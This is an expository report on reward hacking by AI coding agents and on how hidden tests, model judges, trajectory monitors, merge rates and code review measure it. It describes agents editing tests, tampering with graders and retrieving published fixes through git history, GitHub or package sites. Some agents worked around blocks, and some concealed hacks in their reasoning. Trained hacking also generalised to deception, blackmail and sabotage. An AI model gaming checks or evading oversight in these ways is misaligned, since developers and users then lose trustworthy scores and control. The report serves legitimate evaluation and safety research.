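Restricting what an agent can access is more reliable than telling it not to cheat. Thaman compared a common set-up, in which grading scripts and other useful files are stored alongside the agent's work, with a hardened one that protected those files, checked each step and applied stricter rules to submissions. The hardened set-up reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs. The success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the protections did little to hinder legitimate work.

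In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them kept those scores high. This restriction reduced cheating mostly in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated chiefly by editing tests. A model can still special-case the test inputs it can see.

A developer also needs to find the hacks that get through. Gabor and colleagues compared two ways to do this, hidden tests and a language model that read the agent's final code. By their counts, Claude Code produced seven hacked or heuristic solutions that passed the visible tests on the sound problems. The hidden tests caught four of these. They missed the other three because they were too similar to the visible tests, so the same rough rule passed both. They also flagged two honest attempts that were too slow or missed an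 unusual case.

Gabor and colleagues found the model judges much more effective. But apart from spot checks, people reviewed only solutions that an automatic method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed would usually have counted as honest. The programs were also short. In ImpossibleBench, model judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, where changes can span several files. One judge accepted a change that did the opposite of what the task asked because the agent had described it as preserving backward compatibility.

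In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) gave six models a harder detection test, with 517 trajectories, about half of them free of hacks. GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 63% when it could compare several trajectories and 45% when it saw them one at a time, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A language model wrote the trajectories and was told to make the hacks subtle, so these hacks may be harder to catch than typical ones.

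Reading an agent's visible reasoning often helps a judge detect hacking. Baker and colleagues caught far more hacking this way than by watching actions alone. But penalising a model for what its visible reasoning reveals can teach it to conceal its intentions and keep hacking. METR therefore recommends using a detected hack to repair the scoring code, without punishing the model for it, though people can only close the loopholes they notice. Even without such a penalty, visible reasoning can be incomplete. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, two of the four models hid or disguised nearly all their hacks in their reasoning, although nothing in the reward encouraged them to.

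### Effects beyond the tests

Learning to hack tests can change how a model behaves in other situations. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model documents about ways to hack tests, then trained it on coding tasks where those hacks worked. The tasks came from the company's real training. As the model learned to hack, it also became more likely to deceive people, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from ordinary conversations but not from more complex tasks. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a narrow bad habit spreads into broader bad behaviour.

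A surprising remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model in its training instructions that reward hacking is acceptable, then remove that statement after training. The model still hacks during training. The usual explanation for the method's success is that the hacking no longer disobeys instructions, so training reinforces disobedience less, though Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why the method works.

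Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the problem and the remedy. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hinted at two ways to cheat. They then tested the trained models in situations where a model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to hack behaved worse than models that hadn't. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also learned to hack, but they scored about the same as models that never had.

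*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar separation for the hacking itself. Two small models trained with such a prompt hacked arithmetic puzzles at rates near 100%. They almost stopped once the researchers removed the prompt.

Other attempts have had less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models and found no measurable benefit from inoculation. The prompt that asked the model to hack even produced the highest average rate of misalignment. The researchers caution that the rates were low and the error bars wide, so the result is weak evidence either way. The blog post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that hacking learned through reinforcement learning alone did not lead to severe misalignment. Emergent misalignment may therefore depend on the model and on what it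 learned before it started hacking.

Inoculation also has to take place during the training in which a model might learn to hack. Jose and Stastny tried to protect models in advance with about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models then spoke favourably of hacking and defended that view in debate, but after they learned to hack they were more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. An inoculation prompt can also make a model learn to hack faster. A model learns nothing about how to fix the fault from an attempt that passes by hacking, so the developer may avoid the wider harm and still end up with a model that programs poorly.

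It is also unclear how developers would know that inoculation had worked. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found in small, artificial experiments that inoculation often removed misalignment on standard evaluations, but some reappeared when the prompt contained cues from training. For a coding agent, the cue might be a folder of tests laid out like the ones it trained on, which an evaluation made of ordinary conversations would not contain.

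## Agents that look up the known fix

An agent can also pass by copying a correct patch. In the login example, the project's maintainers have already published a fix. An agent that finds this fix can reproduce it line for line, and the website will then correctly refuse an empty password.

Tests of the final code can't detect whether an agent copied the known fix, because identical code gets the same results however the agent produced it. Stronger tests don't help, because a copy passes any test that the maintainers' own fix passes. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, compared the text of passing patches with the known fixes and found no cluster of patches nearly identical to them. But this comparison is only a partial check, because an honest agent may write the same one-line fix as the maintainers, and an agent that copies can reword what it found.

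### How the answer stays within reach

Many benchmarks and training sets use bugs that someone has already fixed, because the tests written for the original fix can serve as the grader. Most programmers track their projects with git, which records each set of changes as a commit. To build a task, a developer usually copies the project with its full history and sets the files back to the commit before the fix. The later commits, including the fix, stay in the folder unless the developer deletes them. An agent can search the commit descriptions for words from the issue and print the fix.

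Deleting the branches and tags that point to later commits may not hide those commits from an agent. Git keeps them until a clean-up routine removes them, and an agent that knows git well can list them (Gui 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*). Code meant to remove later history can also miss whole groups of projects. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes code for SWE-bench Multilingual that removed later history only from Python projects, although the benchmark consists of projects in other languages. After the later history was properly removed, none of eight models scored higher than before. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points and Kimi 2.6 lost 5.

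Earlier history can contain the answer too. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) notes that when a bug returns after an earlier repair, an old commit may show how to fix it. In one case, an agent found the change it needed with a single search for an issue number. The benchmark's standard set-up therefore deletes the whole history.

An agent with internet access can also open the merged pull request on GitHub, or download a newer release of the software and read the corrected file.

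### Cursor's audit

For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Cursor, June 2026), Jain had a language model audit 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw each task and trajectory but not whether the patch passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of successful trajectories. The agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web in 57% of all trajectories and searched the git history in 9%.

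Jain then reran the benchmarks in a stricter set-up that replaced the project's history with a single commit and blocked internet access except to approved sites for installing packages.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard set-up | Strict set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
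| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 (highest effort listed) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro as well. The models lost such different amounts that closing the leaks changed their ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in the standard set-up but lower than both in the strict one. A buyer comparing the standard scores would have chosen partly on how readily each model looks up known fixes.

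The drop is much smaller than the audit alone would suggest. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro used a retrieved fix, those successes account for about 55 of its 87 points, but it lost only 14 when retrieval became harder. It apparently solved about three quarters of those tasks by itself. Some of the lost points may also reflect broken tasks rather than a lack of skill. OpenAI judged about 30% of the benchmark's tasks broken, and copying the original fix may be the most reliable way to pass a test that enforces an unstated requirement.

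Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models retrieve fixes far more often, but the GPT models in the study had generally smaller gaps and did not show the same increase. Agents also made more attempts to retrieve fixes when Jain told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor used copies of the task environments from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later git history. A newer copy should leak less through git, but agents could still find fixes on the web.

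Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that git history alone inflated first-try pass rates on SWE-bench Pro by up to 6.9% for the affected models.

An earlier government review found very little of this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. Hamin and Edelman reported for CAISI in late 2025 that at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs contained a success that depended on newer code. CAISI found only two such cases, both by OpenAI's o3, even though the agents had internet access. The benchmarks, prompts and auditors differ too much to measure a trend, but an evaluator relying on the 2025 figure would have badly underestimated the problem in Cursor's runs.

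### How training teaches retrieval

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model in training at the AI company Poolside that improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend. Its new score of about 64% would have put it ahead of much larger models, but its results on other benchmarks had not jumped. The agent was finding the fixes in the git history. After Poolside removed that history, agents tried to copy the project from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, they tried package registries, web archives and other hosting sites.

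Alibaba's Qwen team saw a similar progression within reinforcement learning. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team had removed the branches, the tags and the stored link to the original project, but late in training, agents began to restore the link, copy the project again or download its history with other tools. This is expected because the standard recipe strongly reinforces an attempt that finds the fix online when the others fail.

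The team kept internet access on because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. It blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the agent that the action was prohibited. With the blocker in place, the model kept improving on SWE-bench Verified, and its average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130. The team reports that it inspected trajectories by hand and found the hacking effectively eliminated. But the rule would not block an agent from downloading a released package by name, as one of Poolside's agents tried to do.

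### Monitoring the trajectory

The Qwen team's later paper, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), directly addresses the retrieval of known fixes in its work on test-based rewards. The team first tried to remove bad tasks by having a language-model agent explore each task's environment and judge whether the instructions were clear and the tests matched them. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be low quality. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

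Good tasks can still leak their answers, so the team also reviewed how the model Qwen-Turbo behaved on its training tasks. The table shows five of the seven suspect behaviours the team counted.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | – | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
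| Looking up the fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving files that contain the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Retrieving solution files was associated with a higher pass rate, but searching the history no longer was, possibly because the team had already removed later commits. These are only correlations, and agents may turn to shortcuts mainly on tasks they find hard, in which case the shortcuts help more than the table suggests.

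The team then added a monitor to training. It logs the agent's commands, network access, git operations, opened and edited files, and final patch. It compares these with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page that shows the merged change, and a match reduces the reward. At regular intervals, another language-model agent reads a sample of recent trajectories, and the team adds any recurring new shortcut to the list.

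Averaged over SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro, the results were as follows. The last row is the sum of the other two.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed after triggering the monitor ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. Austin's employer, who sees only the measured part of the work, makes the same mistake.

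The 20-point rise in clean passes does not mean that the model became 20 points better at fixing bugs, because a success that triggered the monitor counts as a failure even if the model could have solved the task unaided. Opus 4.8 apparently could have done so in most of Cursor's cases. Testing both versions of the model in a sealed environment would show how much of the rise came from better bug fixing and how much from looking up fixes less often.

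A second limit is that the same monitor sets the penalty and defines what counts as clean. If the model learned a route that isn't on the list, its successes by that route would count as clean. Updating the list makes this less likely, but an independent auditor not used in training would give better evidence.

Monitoring a model's actions has an advantage over monitoring its reasoning, because a model can learn to disguise its reasoning. To retrieve a fix from the web, it still has to run a command or open a page, and the log will record that.

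### Searches that find nothing

Agents still look for the known fix when it isn't available. Gui gave nine models 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, after removing all later commits and blocking the network. The agents could read the code and propose a fix but not edit anything. Nearly every model tried to recover the known fix in at least some runs.

The agents often began with an honest attempt and searched for the fix only when they got stuck. They looked first for later commits, then in git's internal storage, then across the whole disk for a newer copy of the code. No agent searched for the fix on two of the easiest tasks, correcting an email address and adding a label to an image format. On a harder task, a DeepSeek model reasoned "It's a benchmark setup", looked for leftover commits and tried to reach the kernel's website. It then gave up searching and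 worked out a plan from the code.

Gui believes that models learn this habit in training environments that leak answers. The Poolside and Qwen reports show that training can produce it, but Gui's experiment did not examine how these nine models were trained. Some of the behaviour counted as severe, such as listing the source code installed on the machine, could also be ordinary investigation.

Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost no sign of the problem in this experiment, and Gui infers that recent Claude models no longer have it. Cursor's audit of the same model contradicts that inference. Gui ran the model 60 times with the network closed and editing disabled, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves with web access.

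In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with and without network access. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the models tried to obtain the known fix in 61% to 90% of trajectories with the network on and 59% to 91% with it off. Attempts were also common on DeepSWE, whose tasks are original, but at most 7.7% of trajectories there both used a shortcut successfully and passed. Three language models judged the trajectories by majority vote, and people who checked a sample agreed with them in 87.8% of cases about whether a model had made an attempt.

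Ludwig and colleagues sharply reduced attempts to look up the fix with a short instruction that told agents to construct their own solution and listed the forbidden sources. Attempts fell to 9–14% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 1–10% on DeepSWE. With the network on, first-try pass rates on SWE-bench Multilingual fell from 81–90% to 73–77%, close to what the models scored with the network off and without the instruction. On DeepSWE, pass rates changed by only a few points in either direction.

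METR had much less success when it told o3 not to cheat, and a similar instruction at Poolside reduced retrieval but did not end it. One plausible reason for the difference from METR's result is that an agent asked only to fix a bug may not treat reading the published fix as cheating. An instruction that names the forbidden sources removes that ambiguity.

### What the score is taken to mean

Looking up an existing fix is good practice at work, because it saves a programmer from spending a day rediscovering a repair that the maintainers released last month. When an agent does this on a benchmark, the fault may therefore lie less in what it did than in how people interpret its score. They usually take the score as evidence that the agent can fix bugs nobody has fixed yet, and a copied patch is poor evidence of that. It would be reasonable evidence of skill at finding existing fixes, if the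 benchmark's designers had set out to measure that.

CAISI's definition of cheating follows this reasoning. An agent cheats when it exploits a gap between what an evaluation task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice, making the measurement less valid. CAISI's *Background* page adds that validity depends on the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the task scores lower than one that exploits them. Whether the model was dishonest is a separate question that depends more on its instructions.

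Besides making the score misleading, rewarding copying in training gives an agent practice at searching but little at diagnosis, so it will be poorly prepared for a new bug with no fix to copy. The agent may also learn to search where its users would not want it to look. Gui notes that on a programmer's own computer, a search of the whole disk would reach other projects and stored passwords.

Researchers disagree about which ways of finding a known fix count as cheating. Ludwig and colleagues count rebuilding the fix from memory as a shortcut, while Gui counts it as honest work. Gui also accepts routine browsing of a project's full history, but the evaluation rules in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) prohibit the usual commands for it. Adams and colleagues decline to call it cheating when an agent working on a graphics task found a similar published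 program, because relating a problem to one already solved is a central engineering skill. Cheating rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

Blocking access to the known fix also has drawbacks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes runs with no network access and no git history from after the issue. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that its coding evaluations will also be fully offline. Running offline is safe but less realistic, and the agent can't read the pages that some issues link to. Cursor compromises by allowing package sites, but an agent can still get the fix from them. CAISI saw o3 install the latest version of a library and read the corrected code there.

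CAISI recommends telling agents exactly which rules apply and then checking the trajectories. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three language models score each trajectory against a list of known cheating methods, with examples of what does and doesn't count. The models are also given the intended solution, which made them more reliable. Evaluators should publish their settings too. CAISI had to read other evaluators' trajectories to learn that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access.

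Neither a sealed environment nor a monitor can stop an agent from remembering the fix, and such recall leaves no command in the log. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes or exact task details for some tasks. Given one task's number and part of its issue title, GPT-5.2 named the right function and the condition the maintainers had added to it. Tasks built from private code are less exposed, and Jain says Cursor prefers them, but outsiders can't check whether those tasks and their tests are sound.

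## Merged pull requests

Work on live projects avoids leaked answers, because nobody has published a fix for a bug that is still open. Researchers and companies often judge agents on such work by how many of their pull requests the projects merge. GitHub records the time of each merge and the account that made it, so a program can count merges across thousands of projects.

A merge shows only that someone with the authority to change a project accepted the change, not that the project needed it, that the work was hard or that the result lasted. In the login example, fixing the login routine counts as one merged pull request, and so does correcting a spelling mistake in the login instructions. The count stays the same even if the maintainers undo the fix a week later because it locks users out.

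### Hacktoberfest

The cloud company DigitalOcean started Hacktoberfest in 2014 to encourage people to contribute to open-source software. Anyone who made four valid pull requests in October earned a T-shirt. According to DigitalOcean (2020), 676 people took part in the first year. By 2020, 169,886 had signed up.

In Hacktoberfest, a pull request to any public project counted unless a maintainer labelled it as spam, whether or not the project's maintainers wanted to take part. In 2020 a popular YouTube video showed people how to make trivial pull requests. *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*, an account of the episode based on an interview with a DigitalOcean employee, describes useless comments added to code and incorrect changes to punctuation.

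A maintainer of the HTML standard wrote on domenic.me that his team had closed 11 spam pull requests in one repository that day and that about four more were arriving every hour. October had not yet begun in his time zone. One of the spam pull requests added the heading "Great Work" to the project's introduction. A maintainer had to open, judge, close and label each one, lock the discussion and report the sender.

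On 3 October, DigitalOcean began requiring maintainers' consent for a pull request to count. A project had to opt in by adding the topic "hacktoberfest" to its page, and a maintainer had to merge the pull request, approve it or label it as accepted. In projects that had not opted in, maintainers could still accept individual pull requests with the label. Haggans (2020) reports that the number of projects with the topic rose from about 2,000 that day to about 63,000 by the end of the month.

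Under the new rule, a spam pull request no longer counted just because the maintainer ignored it. But the rule didn't require the maintainer to be independent of the contributor. Some participants had already created fake repositories and approved their friends' pull requests, and the owner of a fake repository can opt in and merge like anyone else. DigitalOcean excluded some repositories for breaking with the event's values, but a participant in a survey about the 2023 event complained that searches for opted-in projects still turned up spam projects. *Hacktoberfest Post-Event Survey Results* (Quincy, 2024) gives spam as one of the main reasons for dropping the T-shirt in 2023.

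The rule also left maintainers to reject bad pull requests. In 2025 the organisers again offered a T-shirt, this time to the first 10,000 people with six accepted pull requests, according to Frontend Feeds (2025). In 2026 they stopped counting pull requests. Major League Hacking, one of the organisers, explained in *Hacktoberfest 2026* (2026) that AI tools had made it trivially easy to generate a pull request with no real value.

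### Merge rates of agents' pull requests

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses a public dataset called AIDev. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) counts 930,292 pull requests from five agents in the full AIDev release. Most studies use a smaller set with more detailed records, which covers 33,596 pull requests submitted from December 2024 to July 2025 to projects that more than 100 GitHub users had starred (roughly, bookmarked).

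Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, calculated the share merged for each agent and type of task.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged, all tasks | Documentation | Bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 92% | 82% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 74% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 75% | 57% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 71% | 43% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 61% | 42% |

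Across all five agents, projects merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to make software faster. Unmerged pull requests tended to be larger and to fail more of the project's automatic checks.

These agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence of what current agents can do. Even the ranking is unstable. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 agent pull requests from popular Python projects up to November 2025. Its counts give merge rates of 90% for Codex, 76% for Claude Code, 69% for Copilot, 54% for Cursor and 38% for Devin.

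Some of the difference comes from how the studies define merge rate. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues left out pull requests that were still open, while Ehsani and colleagues counted them as unmerged. According to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), 6.9% of the pull requests in the AIDev set were still open, and the share was notably higher for Copilot. Leaving out open pull requests raises the overall merge rate from 71.5% to 76.8%.

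A fairer comparison of agents with people holds the person and the project constant. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues that did this for Claude Code. Projects merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than those the same people had written themselves.

Many merges happen too quickly for a careful review. Russo found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in the AIDev set were merged within six minutes of opening. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. In a set of mostly small Java projects, *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a median of 0.6 hours for pull requests written with agents and 9.7 hours for human ones. Even when a merge is fast, the user may have read the code before opening the pull request, but the merge record doesn't show whether anyone did.

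Scrutiny of agent pull requests has also increased. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the human rate of about 14%. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours. A merge in 2026 is therefore probably better evidence of quality than one in early 2025, and agents could have improved over that period even if their merge rate stayed flat.

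### Who merges and why projects decline

Codex's merge rate is 31 points higher than Copilot's for documentation and 40 points higher for bug fixes, so the type of task doesn't explain the gap. Who opens and merges the pull request may explain more. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through their user's own account, while Copilot and Devin have accounts of their own. If a Codex user throws away three bad attempts before opening a pull request for the fourth, only the fourth enters the record, whereas bad attempts that an agent posts publicly count against it.

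Users also merge their own agents' work. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the same account had opened and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. Even when a different account merges a pull request, another person may not have made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a fintech startup, found session logs in which agents issued the commands to approve and merge pull requests. The logs did not show who had made those decisions.

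Differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests waited for a decision, even after Russo controlled for differences in the changes, the agents and the projects' visible features. An agent will look better than an equally good one if its users run more permissive projects.

Rejection is even less reliable evidence of code quality than merging. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent pull requests for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* and found clear signs of agent failure in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as being replaced by a newer change, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests and found that 38% had received no meaningful human attention and 23% duplicated other work. Only 3% were clearly incorrect implementations,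 although 17% had failed automatic checks.

Some merged pull requests also contain other people's work. Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 7.7% included commits that a reviewer had added before merging, and the agent gets credit for the repaired version.

An agent that chooses its own tasks can exploit these patterns without improving. Suppose it opens 100 pull requests, and projects merge 84% of its documentation changes and 64% of its bug fixes, the averages that Ehsani and colleagues found. Suppose also that a merged bug fix is worth 5 points to a project and a merged documentation change 1 point.

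| | 20 documentation changes, 80 bug fixes | 80 documentation changes, 20 bug fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Merged documentation changes | 16.8 | 67.2 |
| Merged bug fixes | 51.2 | 12.8 |
| Merge rate | 68% | 80% |
| Value to projects | 273 | 131 |

Switching to easier work raises the agent's merge rate by 12 points and cuts the value it produces by more than half. Even if the agent also got worse at fixing bugs, and projects merged only 50% of its bug fixes after the switch, its overall rate would still be 77%. The switch is dysfunction in Austin's sense if the agent would have chosen the first mix without any reward.

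### Reverts and later repairs

A change can also fail after the merge, and maintainers may then repair it or revert (undo) it. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line that people and agents added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines at about the same rate as human lines, but bug fixes and other corrections affected agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human ones. The estimated rate of reverts was 42% higher for agents, but the data were compatible with anything from 43% lower to about three and a half times as high.

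Xia and Miller also found that agents' code needed more maintenance, relative to human code, in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. This relative need for maintenance was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points in that share. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that an unreviewed merge is weaker evidence of quality.

Other studies disagree about how agents' code fares after it is merged. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many human ones and found that the agent pull requests were no more likely to introduce bugs. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways and showed how much such results depend on the method. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code.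 When the analyses treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 found that later commits changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did when they accounted for the fact that lines in the same project often change together.

The share of human lines that later changed also depends on which files are counted. It was 30% without folders for third-party or automatically generated code, and 50% with them. Tools often replace the code in these folders all at once, and the folders held about 34% of the human lines but under 4% of the agents' lines. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the finding about corrections depended on how they classified the purpose of each later commit, so the 49% figure needs some caution.

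Code survival is an ambiguous measure even when researchers calculate it well. People often change code because they are building on it, and they leave code alone if nobody uses it. An agent rewarded for lines that last could add functions that nothing else in the program calls.

### Limits on AI-written contributions

Maintainers have begun to restrict who may send them pull requests. In February 2026, GitHub (2026) announced settings that let a project turn off pull requests or accept them only from its collaborators. The technology analyst firm RedMonk reports that the Ghostty terminal project now permanently bans people who submit bad AI-generated code. The founder of tldraw, a drawing tool, said he would automatically close every pull request from outside the project.

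The Godot game engine project considers review its largest bottleneck. Godot Engine (2026) announced a ban on autonomous agents and a rule that new contributors, defined as people with three or fewer merged pull requests, would need permission to add features or reorganise large parts of the code. The rule gives newcomers time to learn the code through bug fixes and documentation, but it also gives anyone who wants to do larger work a reason to reach four merges, the same threshold Hacktoberfest set for its T-shirt.

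Such rules were rare when the AIDev data was collected. Russo found that only 7 of 316 projects had a policy on agents' contributions that applied to at least one agent pull request. As more projects adopt such rules, merge rates will increasingly describe only the projects that welcome agents. A rejection under a general ban is also not evidence of the patch's quality. Some contributors may hide their use of AI, as people who reported bugs to curl did, and researchers would then count agents' work as human.

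### Making a merge usable as a reward

Training already uses merges indirectly. Many training tasks come from fixes that projects accepted, and SWE-RL rewards a patch for resembling the one a human wrote. These methods rely on past decisions about other people's work, and an agent can't influence those decisions. Rewarding an agent for new merges would require at least three safeguards.

Someone other than the agent would have to assign the tasks, and every assigned task would have to count, including those the agent abandons. In the example above, holding the mix at 20 documentation changes and 80 bug fixes would remove the gain from switching to easier work.

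The person who decides whether to merge a pull request should also have no stake in the agent's score. This excludes the user who launched the agent and any account the agent can control. One way to get independent decisions is to ask maintainers to judge agents' patches outside the normal merge process, as METR has done.

Finally, the agent should receive credit only after the code has gone some time without a revert or a bug fix. Xia and Miller found that corrections accumulate fastest in the first few weeks, so a 30-day wait would catch some failures. But it would also delay every reward, and many faults would still surface later or never lead to a recorded fix.

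Developers would also have to decide how to score pull requests that nobody answers. Counting them as failures punishes good work that a busy maintainer never read. Leaving them out is fairer, but an agent could then benefit from making its weakest changes so large that nobody wants to review them.

The standard training recipe creates another difficulty because it compares several attempts at the same issue. A project will normally merge only one of eight competing fixes, even if all eight are good. A developer could ask maintainers which attempts they would accept, but at 15 minutes per attempt, judging eight attempts at each of 10,000 issues would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. An evaluation with one attempt at each of 200 issues would take only 50 hours.

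## Reviewer approval

Whether a project merges a change depends partly on who opened it, who can merge it and how busy the maintainers are. A reviewer asked only to judge the change has the simpler task of deciding whether the work is good enough. The reviewer can be a maintainer, a paid expert or another language model.

Reviewers can object to problems that tests don't detect. Suppose an agent fixes the login routine by copying a password check into three files. The tests pass, but a reviewer may ask for a single shared check, so that nobody later corrects two copies and forgets the third. The reviewer may still not notice that the check accepts a single space as a password.

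### What reviewers notice

Most programmers and managers expect code review to find defects. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, compared this expectation with actual reviews at Microsoft. Of the 873 programmers they surveyed, 44% named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But only 14% of the 570 review comments they classified concerned defects, and most of those pointed out small logical errors. Another 29% suggested improvements such as removing unused code or making it easier to read.

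Bacchelli and Bird think the main reason is that reviewers struggle to understand the changes. A reviewer can spot a badly named variable by reading one line, but to find a subtle defect they need to know what the change is for and how the surrounding code works. In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. One senior developer had seen many reviews in which someone commented on formatting and missed a security problem.

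Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 findings from nine reviews at a software company and 23 by students. About 75% concerned how easy the code was to understand and change rather than the software's visible behavior. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar ratio among more than 1,400 changes made during review in two projects.

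These ratios cover only the problems that reviewers found, so they don't show what share of all problems review catches. The programmers in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study had also tested their code before the review, which would have removed some of the functional faults. The figures are therefore best read as showing what review adds after testing, which is when a developer of coding agents would normally use review.

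In Austin's terms, reviewer approval measures some of the effort that a test-based reward leaves unmeasured, and that effort has practical value. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two versions of a system with the same functions but different structures. Programmers took 28% longer to add features to the worse-structured version and 36% longer to fix its errors.

Approval is weaker evidence that the code works. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites a Microsoft study's conclusion that reviews there "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors. According to the survey *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), only about 1% of review comments address security, and files with a history of defects often get less rigorous review than clean ones.

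### Large changes and busy reviewers

Reviewers do worse on large changes. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites one study that found review more effective for smaller changes and another that found larger patches did worse on every measure of effectiveness. Large patches attract more comments and more rounds of revision, but the comments may be less useful. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a finding that the share of useful comments falls as a change touches more files.

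*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to miss the defect if the change covered more directories or the developer had handled more reviews, and less likely if the review took longer. The study recommends spreading reviews more evenly and keeping unrelated changes separate.

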